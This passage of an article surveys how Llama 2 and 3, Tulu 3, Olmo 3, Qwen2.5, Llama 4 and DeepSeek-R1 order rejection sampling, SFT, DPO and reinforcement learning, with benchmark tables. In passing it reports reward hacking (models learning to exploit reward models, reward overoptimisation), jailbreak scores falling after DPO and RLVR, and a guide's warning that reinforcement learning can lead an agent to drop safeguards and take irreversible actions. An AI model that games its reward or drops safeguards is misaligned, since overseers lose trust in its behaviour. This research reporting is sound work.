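In their discussion of temperature, Touvron and colleagues describe training as "always starting from the base model on each new RLHF version". If "base model" has its usual meaning, V2 started from the pretrained Llama 2 rather than from V1's weights, and learned from answers that V1 had written. The phrase "successive versions" and the paper's references to iterative refinement might otherwise suggest that a single model was trained further in each round.

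PPO is the exception, since it continued from the rejection-sampling checkpoint of the same version. Another passage seems to contradict this by calling the model that PPO optimizes "pretrained", but the paper uses that word loosely, as in "pretrained chat model checkpoints". The most likely sequence for V5 is therefore a restart from the base model, training on selected answers, and then PPO.

Anthropic's researchers similarly trained a new model in each iteration instead of continuing to train the old one. After a restart, earlier improvements carry over only through the data, as better answers to imitate and a better reward model to select them.

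### What V3 lost

That makes the choice of data critical. Through V3, Touvron and colleagues trained each model only on answers from the version before it. V3 was better overall but worse than earlier versions at writing lines that rhyme, which the team noticed by reading its poems, not from a benchmark.

The Llama 2 paper describes V3's weaker rhyming as forgetting and cites research on networks that lose old skills while learning new ones. But if V3 started from the base model, it had no weights from V1 to overwrite. A likelier explanation is that good rhymes had become rare among V2's selected answers. When each model trains only on its predecessor's selected answers, a skill that weakens slightly in one round has fewer good examples in the next.

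For later versions, the team added the best answers from all earlier rounds. They write that this improved performance considerably and solved the rhyming problem, but give no figures. Other things also changed between V3 and later versions, including the number of comparisons, so nobody outside Meta can tell how much of the improvement came from the older answers.

### The win rates and their judges

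To track progress, Touvron and colleagues compared each version with ChatGPT on 1,586 safety prompts and 584 helpfulness prompts. With their own reward models as judges, Llama 2 won more than half of the comparisons on both measures after V3. These judges may favour Llama 2, since the team had trained it to score well with them. With GPT-4 as the judge, the latest version's win rate was lower but still above 60%.

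Human raters gave Llama 2 a smaller advantage than GPT-4 did. On roughly 4,000 helpfulness prompts, they preferred the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 to ChatGPT 36% of the time and called 31.5% of the comparisons ties. ChatGPT won the other 32.5%, so Llama 2's win rate was about 53% excluding ties. The prompts included no coding or reasoning tasks. They also differed from the prompts GPT-4 judged, so the difference between the human and GPT-4 results is only approximate.

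Touvron and colleagues took two precautions against overestimating their progress. They checked it with a second, more general reward model trained on public comparisons, which did not diverge from human preferences. They also used answers from both the new and previous versions in the next batch of annotation, so annotators compared the two versions without extra work.

### Llama 3: six rounds from the pretrained model

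*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds, each with the same steps:

1. Train a reward model from the pretrained checkpoint on all the comparisons collected so far.
2. Have the best earlier chat model write 10 to 30 answers to each prompt, and keep the one with the highest reward.
3. Run SFT on the pretrained model with these answers, other synthetic data and a little human-written data.
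4. Run DPO on the SFT checkpoint with recent comparisons.
5. Use the resulting models to collect comparisons and write answers for the next round.

At each training stage the team also averaged the weights of models trained with different data or settings. This time the starting points are explicit. The reward model and SFT both start from the pretrained checkpoint, and only DPO continues from another stage.

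| | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Five versions | Six rounds |
| First supervised answers | Public data, then 27,540 human annotations | Answers from the last Llama 2 model |
| Reward model starts from | A chat checkpoint | The pretrained checkpoint |
| SFT on selected answers starts from | Apparently the base model | The pretrained checkpoint |
| Training after that | PPO, but only after V4 | DPO in every round |

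The first round had no earlier Llama 3 chat model to draw on. Scialom told Latent Space that the team considered paying for human answers again, but expected them to be worse than Llama 2's. So the last Llama 2 chat model answered the prompts, and Llama 3 began its post-training by imitating those answers. In effect, Llama 3's rounds continued Llama 2's, even though the new base model shared no weights with the old one.

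Annotators could also improve the answer they preferred, either by editing it or by telling the model what to fix. This produced a ranking of three answers, with the edited one at the top. Scialom gives the example of two bad pieces of code, where choosing the less bad one teaches the model little but a corrected version shows it an answer it might never have sampled.

### One prompt through two rounds

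For example, a chat model asked for a four-line rhyming poem might write a good one 1% of the time. In the first round, an annotator compares two of its poems and prefers the one that comes closer to rhyming, and the reward model learns from this choice. The chat model then writes 20 more poems. The chance that at least one is good is $1-0.99^{20}$, or 18%. If the reward model always scores good poems above bad ones and SFT reproduces the selected answers perfectly, the next model writes good poems 18% of the time. DPO on the annotator's comparison may raise this further, but the example ignores that gain.

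In the second round, the annotator sees two poems by the new model. Both might rhyme, so the annotator picks the one with better rhythm. The team trains a new reward model on both the old comparison and the new one. The chat model again writes 20 poems, now with a 98% chance that at least one is good. The team discards the first round's weights and trains the pretrained model on the newly selected poem. It then runs DPO on the rhythm comparison, so the earlier rhyme comparison affects the new model only through the reward model.

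The two rounds took 40 samples. A single round would have reached 33% with 40 samples and needed 400 to reach 98%. Rounds are attractive in theory because each one starts searching from the previous round's result.

The same arithmetic applies to flaws that the reward model wrongly scores highly. If 1% of answers contain such a flaw, two rounds can spread it to almost all of them. The Llama 3 team found too many emojis, exclamation marks and apologies in the data from its early rounds, and wrote rules to remove or rebalance them.

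Rounds also stop helping when selection adds no new information. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that training the 405-billion-parameter model on its own coding answers did not help and could make it worse, although the 8- and 70-billion-parameter models improved a lot when trained on a larger model's answers. The team then ran each solution through automatic checks and tests, and let the model revise any that failed. The test results provided information that the model could not have learned by imitating itself, and about 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but right after revision.

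### Why DPO gets only the latest comparisons

In each round, Llama 3's reward model drew on all the comparisons available at that point, while DPO used mainly the latest batches. Both left out pairs in which the annotator saw little difference.

A reward model has to score whatever the chat model writes, including occasional mistakes. Old comparisons still help with that, since a bad answer from round one is still bad in round six. DPO doesn't use a reward model and changes the chat model's probabilities directly. At the start of the stage, the model is identical to its reference, so every pair has the same weight in the DPO loss, whether or not the model would still write either answer. A pair from an old model therefore counts as much as a recent one, but may correct a mistake that the model no longer makes. The Llama 3 team gives a similar reason, which is that recent comparisons are closer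 to the answers of the model being trained.

Llama 3's preference pairs are close to on-policy but not strictly so, because the best models from earlier rounds generated the answers, while DPO trained a new SFT checkpoint that had started from the pretrained model. In DPO's ideal case, the reference model generates the pairs. Llama 3's recipe approximates this by training the SFT checkpoint to imitate the models that generated them.

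### DPO instead of PPO

The Llama 3 team also tried PPO but chose DPO because it needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially on IFEval, a benchmark for following explicit instructions. More generally, the team wanted simple methods, and it considered reinforcement learning less stable and harder to scale.

DPO saves compute by avoiding sampling during training, which would take a lot of compute for Llama 3's largest model because it has almost six times as many parameters as Llama 2's. DPO's fixed preference pairs become outdated during a round, but training in rounds partly makes up for this because the next round replaces them.

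The performance argument is harder to assess, because the team published no scores for the PPO models and did not say how much it tuned them. DPO also needed two changes. When the loss covered the special tokens that mark the end of a message, models tended to repeat themselves or stop abruptly, so the team excluded those tokens from the loss. It also added an SFT term on the preferred answer, weighted at 0.2, to keep that answer's probability from falling. The standard DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so it can improve while both become less likely.

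### How much do the rounds contribute?

Neither Llama paper compares many rounds with one round on the same total amount of data. Llama 2's win rates rose while many other things changed. More than half of all its comparisons arrived in the last four of the 14 weeks, annotators moved on to harder prompts, and Meta added PPO near the end. For Llama 3, Meta published the finished models' scores but no round-by-round comparison. *RLHF Workflow* (2024), an open guide to repeated preference training, says Llama 2 and Anthropic's Claude demonstrated that the approach significantly improves performance. That claim is too strong for Llama 2, because its results can't separate the effect of repetition from the effects of the other changes.

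Because both recipes restart from the pretrained model, their last round is a single pass over the accumulated data. The missing experiment is to compare that round with a similar pass over the same number of preference comparisons, all between answers from the first model. Anthropic's experiment with 44,000 comparisons comes close to this, and its result favours rounds.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran a more detailed, small-scale test. They trained a 410-million-parameter model with PPO in four rounds, using 70-million-parameter reward models. A separate 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for the human judges. In each round they collected comparisons on 1,000 prompts, so they could vary which data they kept and where the model restarted.

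In one version, the reward model trained only on the newest comparisons and the chat model restarted from its SFT checkpoint. Every round therefore used the same amount of data, and only its source changed. In the first round, the true score fell below zero once the model had drifted far from its starting point, but by the fourth round it stayed positive at a similar distance. This supports Meta's reason for collecting fresh comparisons.

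Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked even better, which is consistent with Meta's practice of keeping all of them for the reward model. Part of that advantage comes from having more data, since constant-size samples of the pooled data did not do as well. Most methods gained little after three rounds.

The starting checkpoint also mattered, and models that restarted from the SFT checkpoint were the most robust. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the latest model, it could not recover from early mistakes, and its average true score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. They tested only small models, and a larger reward model made some of the weaker methods more competitive. Still, the result helps explain why restarting suited Meta, whose reward models also began with little data.

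*Is it RL or Data?* (2026) isolates the effect of repeated rejection sampling on tasks with checkable answers. It trained one model on its own correct answers in a single round, and another in three rounds on the same prompts, with new answers sampled from the latest model each round. The three-round model scored 3.2 percentage points higher on the test problems but showed no gain on problems of a different kind. That difference is not much more than the change of up to 2.3 points from running the same evaluation on another machine.

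GRPO on the same prompts still scored 7.7 points higher than the three-round model. Repetition did bring rejection sampling closer to reinforcement learning, as Touvron and colleagues said, but here it closed only about 30% of the gap. GRPO generates new answers at every step and also trains on the wrong ones, which each rejection-sampling round discards.

### Rounds in 2025 and 2026

Many open recipes after Llama 3 ran each stage once. *Tulu 3* went through SFT, DPO and RLVR a single time, and Meta changed the sequence for Llama 4. Repeated rounds nevertheless remained in use, and in a November 2026 talk Lambert describes modern post-training as taking a base model through many rounds of new synthetic answers scored by a reward model or another language model.

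*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes the closest successor to Meta's method, in which developers repeatedly improve conversational models already in use. At every model update, they rebuild the rejection-sampling data using prompts from recent user traffic, whereas paid annotators wrote the prompts for each round of Llama 2. The deployed models have 70 billion parameters, but 405-billion-parameter models trained in parallel also write candidate answers.

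Other developers repeat stages within a longer recipe. *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter vision model that goes through SFT and reinforcement learning, then through both again, each time on data chosen by rejection sampling. In a test of the second reinforcement learning pass, the average mathematics score rose from 60.37 to 62.24. The repeated version also had an additional training phase, so the gain may come from more training rather than from the newly selected data.

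*Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a looser form of feedback, in which successful answers from preliminary reinforcement learning runs go into the SFT data for the main model. Nemotron 3 Ultra, released in June 2026, repeats a different stage, with two iterations of distillation from specialist models.

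## Preference training before or after reinforcement learning

Llama 3 ended every round with DPO and had no reinforcement learning stage. Developers who wanted to add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards had to decide whether to run it before or after preference training. Tulu 3, Olmo 3 and Qwen2.5 put DPO first, Llama 4 put it last, and several 2026 recipes list no preference stage at all. Tulu 3 and Olmo 3 both compared starting reinforcement learning from an SFT checkpoint with starting from a DPO checkpoint, and the DPO start generally performed better. Neither comparison includes a run with DPO after reinforcement learning.

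### How Tulu 3 builds its pairs

In *Tulu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3.1 base models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters using SFT, then DPO, then RLVR, running each stage once. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that publishes its data and code along with its models, ran the project.

The team built the DPO pairs largely automatically. For each prompt, they picked four models at random from a pool and had each write an answer. GPT-4o rated every answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest mean rating became the preferred one, and a random pick from the lower-rated answers became the rejected one.

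In some of Tulu 3's preference pairs, its own SFT model wrote one of the answers. The prompts reused from SFT yielded 19,444 such pairs, plus 96,911 pairs written only by other models. Including the model's own answers raised the average score. Adding new prompts also helped, but adding more pairs for the same prompts did not. Training on 383,000 pairs from 64,000 prompts worked about as well as training on one pair per prompt. The final mixes contained 271,409 pairs for the 8B model and 334,302 for the 70B model.

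In trials on an early checkpoint, standard DPO lowered the average score from 55.7 to 55.2. A version that divides by the length of each answer raised it to 57.3:

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer. Without dividing by $|y|$, a long answer can change the loss more than a short one simply because it has more tokens. The settings mattered at least as much as the formula. With a lower β and three epochs instead of one, the same version scored only 46.8.

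Lambert and colleagues also compared DPO with PPO for the preference stage. They trained a reward model on one of their DPO mixes and ran PPO on the same prompts. PPO's average score was slightly lower. It took about 28 hours on two eight-GPU servers, while DPO took about 4 hours on one, so PPO used about 14 times the compute. The team trained the reward model only once and thought more tuning might improve PPO, so the difference in compute is a firmer reason for choosing DPO than the difference in scores.

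### What each stage added

RLVR used 29,946 prompts: 7,473 school-level problems from the GSM8K training set, 7,500 competition problems from the MATH training set, and 14,973 instructions with constraints that a program can check, such as a required number of paragraphs. The reward was 10 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The 405B model trained only on the MATH problems, because the instruction prompts had helped little in early runs and the model already did very well on GSM8K.

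The table gives each model's scores after SFT, DPO and RLVR, in that order. IFEval measures instruction-following, and AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answer to GPT-4 Turbo's.

| Benchmark | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 60.6, 64.7, 65.1 | 72.6, 76.2, 76.2 | 77.5, 79.6, 80.7 |
| GSM8K | 76.2, 84.3, 87.6 | 91.1, 93.5, 93.5 | 93.6, 94.2, 95.5 |
| MATH | 31.5, 42.0, 43.7 | 53.7, 62.3, 63.0 | 63.4, 59.9, 67.3 |
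| IFEval | 72.8, 81.1, 82.4 | 82.1, 82.6, 83.2 | 82.4, 85.0, 86.0 |
| AlpacaEval | 12.4, 33.5, 34.5 | 26.3, 49.6, 49.8 | 30.4, 49.8, 51.4 |
| Safety | 93.1, 87.2, 85.5 | 94.4, 89.0, 88.3 | 87.7, 85.5, 86.7 |

The average covers twelve benchmarks for the 8B and 70B models and ten for the 405B model. DPO raised it more than RLVR did at every size, but AlpacaEval accounts for about 43% of DPO's gain at 8B, 54% at 70B and 89% at 405B. AlpacaEval measures preferences, so preference training should help most there.

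RLVR's effect was narrower. At 8B, the three benchmarks it targeted gained 6.3 points in total, while the other nine lost 1.5. At 70B, the average didn't change. The team noticed that this model had hardly drifted from its DPO checkpoint, probably because of a lower learning rate. At 405B, DPO had lowered the MATH score by 3.5 points, so almost half of RLVR's 7.4-point gain there recovered that loss.

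These small gains took more compute than the DPO stage did. On eight GPUs, the final DPO run for the 8B model took 10 hours and the RLVR run took 65, although the team used a checkpoint from before the end of the RLVR run.

The safety score, which combines six tests, fell as the averages rose. The 8B model lost most on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. On the Do-Anything-Now set, its score fell from 88.3 after SFT to 69.7 after DPO and 62.0 after RLVR. On XSTest, which also checks that a model answers harmless questions that sound dangerous, its score rose from 90.4 to 92.4 and then 93.3. A likely reason for the losses is that neither DPO nor RLVR rewarded safety directly. GPT-4o did not rate the DPO answers for safety, and the RLVR prompts covered only mathematics and formatting.

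Lambert and colleagues chose checkpoints by their scores on some of these benchmarks, which could inflate the results, so they kept a second set of benchmarks out of development. On the five benchmarks from this second set that they compared across stages, the 8B model averaged 29.9, 31.9 and 32.4, and the 70B model averaged 41.0, 44.4 and 44.4. The same pattern here suggests that the gains are not just an effect of selection.

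### Tulu 3's test of the starting point

To see how much RLVR depends on the DPO stage, Lambert and colleagues ran RLVR on GSM8K from two development checkpoints, a DPO model and the SFT model they had trained it from. They used four strengths of drift penalty, with β between 0.01 and 0.1.

Both starting models reached the same reward on the training problems, but with the same β, the SFT model drifted further from its starting checkpoint. The stronger starting model usually did better on the test problems.

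A larger drift is what one would expect when a weaker model has to reach the same level. Suppose a model must answer a question correctly 90% of the time. If it starts at the 8B SFT model's average on GSM8K, 76.2%, the smallest possible divergence from its starting point is

$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.762} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.238} \approx 0.063$$

If it starts at the DPO model's 84.3%, the minimum is about 0.014, four to five times smaller. Real runs drift much further than this minimum because they also change the wording of answers.

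In other Tulu 3 runs, more drift usually meant a lower average across all benchmarks, which is some reason to prefer the starting checkpoint that needs less drift. But Tulu 3 measured drift from each run's own starting checkpoint, and the DPO model had already moved away from the SFT model before its run began, so the comparison doesn't show which route ends up further from the SFT model.

The test also covers only GSM8K, where the SFT model already succeeded most of the time. The SFT model was weaker than the DPO model, so a better SFT model might have done just as well without DPO. Since no run applied DPO after RLVR, the result is evidence about whether to include DPO before RLVR, but not about which should come first.

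Two other experiments by Lambert and colleagues are relevant to how the stages are combined. Adding a reward model's score to the verifiable reward, which would have put both signals in one stage, gave noisier results and lower GSM8K scores than the verifiable reward alone. The team also tried a second preference stage after DPO, in which the model generated new response pairs during training and a reward model judged them. This brought little or no gain on GSM8K and lowered MATH scores, and the team did not pursue it far.

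The institute used the same order in its next models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that, after its first RLVR pass, the 13-billion-parameter model scored lower on GSM8K and MATH than an earlier development version. The team then trained it further with RLVR, finishing with MATH problems alone, and both scores rose. The nominally three-stage recipe thus included several consecutive reinforcement learning runs.

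### Olmo 3: pairing good answers with bad ones

By late 2025, most open recipes for reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, had dropped preference training. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) brought it back in *Olmo 3* for a different purpose. They wanted DPO to improve reasoning beyond what further imitation could achieve.

Tulu 3's method of building preference pairs needs a varied pool of models, but few reasoning models had chains of thought available, so Ettinger and colleagues used only two. For each prompt, Qwen3 32B wrote the preferred answer and the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected one. The team assumed the larger model's answer was better instead of having a judge compare them. This approach is called delta learning because it relies on the difference between the two answers.

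On ten benchmarks, the larger Qwen model averages 83.2 and the smaller one 35.1. A 7-billion-parameter development version of Olmo 3 averaged 70.3 after SFT. When Ettinger and colleagues continued SFT on the preferred answers alone, its average fell to 64.5 and its score dropped on every benchmark. Using DPO on the pairs instead raised the average to 72.9.

Imitating a better model, Qwen, made Olmo 3 worse. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that Qwen's answers were weaker than the examples Olmo 3 had already learned from. SFT trains a model to imitate the whole answer, including its weaknesses, while DPO trains it on the difference between two answers. If both answers open with the same sentence, for example, that sentence's probability cancels out of the standard DPO loss, so training distinguishes the answers only from the point where they diverge.

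Neither answer in these preference pairs comes from Olmo 3, even though Tulu 3 found that including a model's own answers helps. A large enough difference in quality between the two answers seems to have made up for the lack of Olmo 3's own.

Work on Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers without a long chain of thought, also points to the importance of contrast between chosen and rejected answers. The team first updated Tulu 3's method with newer models and a newer judge, but the resulting model averaged 55.4, no better than the 55.5 from the old OLMo 2 data. Nearly all the answers were now good, so the model learned little from the pairs. Including answers from weak models and always using the worst answer as the rejected one raised the average to 57.4. Combining these pairs with the Qwen pairs raised it to 60.4, up from 51.9 after SFT.

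### Reinforcement learning with and without DPO first

Ettinger and colleagues then ran a comparison like Tulu 3's, but on ten benchmarks. They trained the 7B reasoning model with reinforcement learning for 1,000 steps, starting from either the SFT or the DPO checkpoint. The rewards covered mathematics, code, instruction-following and general chat, and a language model judged the chat responses.

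| Benchmark | SFT | SFT, DPO | SFT, RL | SFT, DPO, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten | 70.1 | 72.7 | 71.9 | 74.1 |
| AIME 2025, competition mathematics | 57.6 | 62.7 | 62.4 | 64.2 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 67.8 | 75.1 | 70.7 | 73.4 |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 45.8 | 48.6 | 42.7 | 50.2 |
| ZebraLogic, logic puzzles | 57.9 | 60.6 | 63.1 | 62.9 |
| IFEval, instruction-following | 77.9 | 75.9 | 82.8 | 82.3 |

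Reinforcement learning added 1.8 points to the SFT checkpoint and 1.4 to the DPO checkpoint. Running DPO first therefore reduced the gain from reinforcement learning by 0.4 points, but DPO itself added 2.6. The gains from the two stages seem to be mostly separate.

The full sequence's 2.2-point advantage is larger than the evaluation noise. Ettinger and colleagues measured how much each benchmark score varies across repeated evaluations, and their figures imply an error of about 0.2 points in the ten-benchmark average. But they trained each path only once, so the variation between training runs is unknown. GPQA, the noisiest of the ten benchmarks, accounts for a third of the advantage, which falls to 1.6 points without it.

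Ettinger and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning from an SFT model never overtakes reinforcement learning from a DPO model. Their table has two small exceptions, ZebraLogic and IFEval, both within the noise. The advantage of starting from DPO depends on the rewards. Where reinforcement learning trained a skill directly, as with the math problems in the OMEGA benchmark, both models ended at about the same level. On AlpacaEval, which reinforcement learning did not improve, the DPO model kept its lead.

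Before each run, they removed problems that the starting model solved in more than 62.5% of attempts, so the two runs used different problems. To check whether this favoured one starting model, they also trained the SFT model on the problems chosen for the DPO model, and it made little difference.

The DPO checkpoint's outputs were less varied (lower in entropy) than the SFT checkpoint's, which is often a bad sign for reinforcement learning. But the DPO checkpoint solved more AIME problems at least once when given up to 32 attempts.

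As in Tulu 3, this comparison removes a stage rather than reordering the stages. The full sequence also uses more training data, since its DPO stage uses up to 200,000 pairs written by Qwen models. A sequence with DPO last could have used the same pairs and might have scored higher or lower than 74.1.

### What reinforcement learning does to earlier preferences

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, recommends SFT, then DPO, then GSPO, a relative of GRPO that reweights whole answers instead of single tokens. It argues that a model should learn taste and safety before reinforcement learning optimizes it for task success. Otherwise the model may sacrifice politeness or a safeguard to complete a few more tasks. A web agent that drops a safeguard could take an irreversible action on a user's behalf.

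Putting preferences first protects them only if later training has a reason to keep them. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning has no drift penalty, so nothing in the objective holds the model near its DPO checkpoint. The 32-billion-parameter reasoning model was first released after 750 steps of reinforcement learning, and the team later continued the same run to 2,300 steps:

| Benchmark | SFT | DPO | RL, 750 steps | RL, 2,300 steps |
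|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| IFBench, unfamiliar instructions | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| Safety | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |
| AlpacaEval | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

On AlpacaEval, DPO raised the model's score by 9.5 points, but the longer reinforcement learning run returned it to exactly its SFT level. Olmo 3.1 Instruct, at the same size, also fell from 69.7 to 59.8 during reinforcement learning. The 7B reasoning model rose slightly, from 50.6 to 52.1. Safety improved throughout in the 32B reasoning model, so the concern raised in the guide does not apply equally to every preference.

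These results also limit what we can conclude from the comparison of starting points, which stopped at 1,000 steps. If reinforcement learning gradually removes part of what DPO added, the model that started from DPO may lose some of its lead in a longer run.

DPO can still help in ways that don't show up in scores measured right after it. Stronger models tend to write longer answers, so preference pairs like Olmo 3's also teach a model to be long-winded. For the Instruct models, Ettinger and colleagues kept only the chat pairs whose two answers differed in length by at most 100 tokens. This lowered mathematics scores after DPO, but the 7B model ended up better after reinforcement learning. They suggest that a concise model makes better use of the 8,000 tokens that training allowed for each answer. Runs that started from the wordier, higher-scoring checkpoint tended to become unstable or get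 worse earlier. The DPO checkpoint with the best score was therefore not the best starting point for reinforcement learning, and the same is often true of SFT checkpoints.

### Qwen2.5 assigns the skills the other way round

Alibaba's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) also describes DPO followed by reinforcement learning with GRPO, but each stage teaches nearly the opposite of what it teaches in Tulu 3. The report calls the two stages offline and online reinforcement learning, since only GRPO needs the model to generate new answers during training.

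Qwen2.5's offline stage covers reasoning, factuality and instruction-following, which are hard to score accurately with a reward model. The answers are generated before training starts, so the developers can check them first and discard doubtful pairs. The online stage covers truthfulness, helpfulness, conciseness, relevance, harmlessness and bias reduction. Here the developers rely on a reward model to detect small differences between answers, and it can score new answers as fast as Qwen2.5 generates them.

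| | First, with DPO | Then, with reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 | General quality, as rated by GPT-4o | Mathematics and checkable instructions |
| Qwen2.5 | Reasoning, factuality, instruction-following | Helpfulness, conciseness, harmlessness and similar qualities |

Tulu 3 and Qwen2.5 both run DPO before reinforcement learning, but Tulu 3 trains skills with checkable answers in the second stage, while Qwen2.5 trains them in the first. An experiment on the order of the algorithms therefore provides little evidence about the order of the skills, unless it holds one of the two orders fixed.

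Leaving reasoning to the offline stage, as Qwen2.5 did, made sense when the online reward came from a reward model. The case for it is much weaker when a program can check the answers. The program's results stay reliable however much the model changes, which removes the main objection to training mathematics online.

Developers can also move preference training closer to reinforcement learning without changing its loss. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes a form of DPO in which the model that writes the answers receives the latest weights every $s$ training steps. DPO is fully online when $s=1$ and is the usual offline stage when that model is never updated.

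### Llama 4 puts DPO last

Meta's announcement of its Llama 4 models, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), describes a sequence of light SFT, then online reinforcement learning, then light DPO. Meta argues that SFT and DPO can constrain a model too much, so that it explores less during reinforcement learning and becomes less accurate, particularly in reasoning, coding and mathematics.

Meta changed the data along with the order. It used existing Llama models to rate the SFT examples for difficulty and removed more than half of them as too easy. It removed 95% for Behemoth, the largest model, which has nearly two trillion parameters. During reinforcement learning, Meta alternated between training the model and using it to select prompts of medium or high difficulty. The final DPO stage dealt with "corner cases related to model response quality".

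Meta says that the harder prompts brought "a step change in performance", but its announcement gives no scores for individual stages and no comparison with another order. It reports results for the finished models, which also differ from Llama 3 in architecture and pretraining. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent compilation of public information with almost the same title as the announcement, lists the same three stages but adds no new test of them.

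Evidence from other work supports Meta's argument about SFT better than its argument about DPO. Several groups, including Kang and colleagues, found that long SFT can lower the final score after reinforcement learning. The closest evidence on DPO is Olmo 3's comparison. The model that started reinforcement learning from DPO had lower entropy, as Meta would predict, but it solved more problems within 32 attempts and finished with a higher score. Olmo 3's preference pairs were unusual, though, because the team designed them to teach reasoning. Pairs that mainly reward a pleasant style might restrict exploration more.

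A better argument for DPO at the end is that a short stage could restore tone and clarity after reinforcement learning, with no later training to undo the repair. Reinforcement learning with checkable answers does not reward these qualities, and Olmo 3's AlpacaEval scores suggest that a long run can undo earlier work on them. But DPO could then damage reasoning skills, as it did when it lowered the MATH score of Tulu 3's 405B model. Meta's insistence on a light DPO stage suggests that it saw this risk too.

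A fair test would start from one SFT checkpoint and run the same two stages in both orders. Preference pairs from the SFT model suit a DPO stage that comes first, but after reinforcement learning the model may no longer make the mistakes they correct. Collecting new pairs for the run that ends with DPO would change the data as well as the order. Liu and colleagues swapped DPO and GRPO in small models, but they measured the models' opinions, not their reasoning or answer quality.

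### Recipes of 2026

In their June 2026 survey, Lambert and Timbers outline the stages of five recent models, and none of the outlines includes DPO:

| Model | Stages in the survey |
|---|---|
| MiMo Flash v2 (Xiaomi) | SFT, specialist teachers, distillation into one model |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | SFT on text, then joint reinforcement learning on text and images |
| GLM-5 (Z.ai) | SFT, then reinforcement learning for reasoning, for agents and for general use |
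| Nemotron 3 Ultra (Nvidia) | SFT, then two iterations of distillation from specialists |
| MAI-Thinking-1 (Microsoft) | Reinforcement learning of specialists, SFT on their outputs, more reinforcement learning |

Outlines this short can leave out a minor stage. Lambert and Timbers also note that MiMo's teachers went through older kinds of post-training, which could include preference pairs. DPO is clearly no longer a main step in these recipes, but some may still use it.

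A recipe without a preference stage can still train on preferences. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning includes open-ended chat prompts, and a language model judge scores each answer between 0 and 1. Ettinger and colleagues found that training on instruction-following alone raised IFEval scores but lowered AlpacaEval scores, whereas the full mixture kept both high. They credit the judge's scores with keeping the chat answers well formed. A developer who already uses such a judge during reinforcement learning has less need for separate preference pairs, and the judge scores the model's current answers throughout the run.

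DPO's main advantage over reinforcement learning, its low cost, also matters less to a laboratory that already runs reinforcement learning at large scale. It matters more to smaller teams, some of which still use DPO. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), on an open family of models released in October, describes DPO runs that start from the SFT model. Its developers compare DPO on fixed pairs, the length-normalized form used in Tulu 3, and an online form. They also test several ways of combining offline and online training.

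## Returning to supervised training after reinforcement learning

DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, two of the best-known reasoning recipes of 2025, both use SFT followed by reinforcement learning, then repeat the two stages. Because long SFT tends to undo earlier reinforcement learning, the developers include answers from the reinforced model in the second SFT dataset. DeepSeek starts the second SFT stage from the base model, while Qwen continues from the reinforced one.

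### R1-Zero skips SFT

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek released two reasoning models, R1-Zero and R1, in January 2025 and describes both in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). *Nature* published a version by Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, that September.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying GRPO directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. It skipped human examples of reasoning because it suspected they would limit what the model could find for itself. Each prompt used a fixed template with instructions to reason between two tags and then answer. One reward depended on whether the answer matched a known solution or the code passed tests, and a second reward of equal weight depended on whether the response used the tags correctly. DeepSeek did not use reward models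 here because it had seen models learn to exploit them in long training runs.

The run lasted 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 answers per question. DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest checkpoint every 400 steps, so the drift penalty measured drift from the starting point only during the first 400 steps. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and a majority vote over 16 answers reached 86.7%. The chains of thought grew much longer, and words that signal second thoughts, such as "wait" and "mistake", became five to seven times as common.

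DeepSeek notes that the pretraining data for R1-Zero's base model contained a lot of mathematics and code, and that some of the web pages included answers written by OpenAI's models. R1-Zero's success therefore fits the finding of Bansal and colleagues that direct reinforcement learning works when pretraining has included enough worked mathematics.

R1-Zero's output had flaws the rewards did not measure. It was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese within one chain of thought. The text after the reasoning gave the final answer without explaining it. Training had covered only reasoning tasks, so the model was also weak at writing and open-ended questions. It scored 46.6 on IFEval, compared with 86.1 for DeepSeek-V3, the chat model DeepSeek had made from the same base.

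### The four stages of R1

R1's first stage is a cold start, a short round of SFT that gives the model a usable reasoning format before reinforcement learning. For the training data, DeepSeek sampled several solutions from R1-Zero for each of thousands of prompts and kept those that were correct and readable. DeepSeek-V3 then cleaned up the solutions and translated the reasoning into the language of the question. Human annotators rewrote some examples in a conversational style, a language model imitated that style in further examples, and people checked the results.

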